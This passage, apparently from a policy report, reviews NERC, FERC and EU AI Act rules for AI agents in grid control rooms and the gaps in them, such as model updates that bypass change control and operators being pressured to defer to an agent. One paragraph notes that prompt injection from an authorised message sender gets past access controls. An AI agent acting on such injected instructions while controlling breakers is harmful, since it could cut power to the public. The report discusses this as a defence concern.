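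All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies point out that current international AI standards are written mostly for office IT, so a utility that wants to follow the guidance has to turn much of it into technical requirements itself.

### Rules on AI in grid operation in late 2026

NERC does not seem to have a reliability standard specifically for AI agents. Its white paper on AI in real-time operations, summarised by the American Public Power Association, is not binding. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) examines whether existing security standards protect well enough against emerging risks.

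NERC's latest AI-related proposal concerns electricity demand. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November on large computing loads. The proposals address the risk of data centres disconnecting together, not the use of AI agents in control rooms.

The general standards still apply to a utility that uses an agent. People in real-time operating positions must hold a NERC certificate, so an agent cannot simply take an operator's place. But the certification rule does not specify how much work a certified operator may leave to an agent, so an operator could approve 20 of its proposals an hour without checking them and still hold a valid certificate.

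Security rules are also becoming stricter for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for systems that NERC classes as low-impact. Small sites like the Polish wind and solar farms would often fall into this class. Starting in October 2028, another standard, CIP-015-1, will require utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, which could help them notice an intruder using an agent's account.

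According to the task force, New York State already had mandatory reliability rules stricter than NERC's in 2004. US law still allows the state to go further than the national standards, so it could set its own conditions for AI agents on its grid, but it seems to have no rule specifically for them.

The most direct legal provision is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Such systems need risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, and must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An agent that sheds load to protect equipment would probably fall into this class, while one that sorts maintenance requests probably would not.

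The Act was originally due to apply these duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so the dates in older compliance guides may be wrong. The duties do not specify what a grid operator most needs to know, such as how many alarms an agent may miss or how quickly people must be able to disconnect it.

### What the old recommendations do not cover

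The investigators assumed that a control system stays the same until someone at the utility or its supplier installs a change. NERC's standard CIP-010, which requires utilities to record the approved configuration of important systems and control changes to it, rests on the same assumption. Ampyx Cyber points out that a supplier's model update can change what an AI tool recommends without changing anything in that record. An employee could also connect an approved tool to a new source of data. A utility would need to treat both as changes and repeat its functional check after either one.

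The security recommendations mostly restrict who can reach a system. They would not stop a prompt injection from a sender who is allowed to submit messages, so protection against that attack has to come from limiting what the agent can do after it reads the message.

NERC's standard for spoken instructions requires the recipient to repeat each instruction and the sender to confirm it, which catches misheard words. An AI agent can repeat an instruction perfectly and still choose the wrong breakers, so it would be more useful for the agent to send back a list of the breakers it intends to operate and the power flows it expects afterwards.

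None of the recommendations deals with many utilities depending on one supplier's model. The task force came closest when it noted the unintended effects of using manufacturers' recommended settings for generator relays. For AI, regulators could keep a register of which utilities use which models, what equipment the agents can control, and when they receive updates. Regulators would need this information to know how much of the grid a single faulty update could affect.

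The task force's proposal to protect operators who shed load also needs to be extended to operators who work with AI agents. An operator might refuse an agent's recommendation to cut 500 MW, or cut the power when the agent advises waiting. If the decision turns out badly, the record will show that the operator overruled the agent. Operators who expect blame for this will tend to follow the agent even when they have good reason not to. A utility could reduce that pressure by promising in writing to judge decisions by what the operator knew at the time, whether or not the operator followed the agent's advice.
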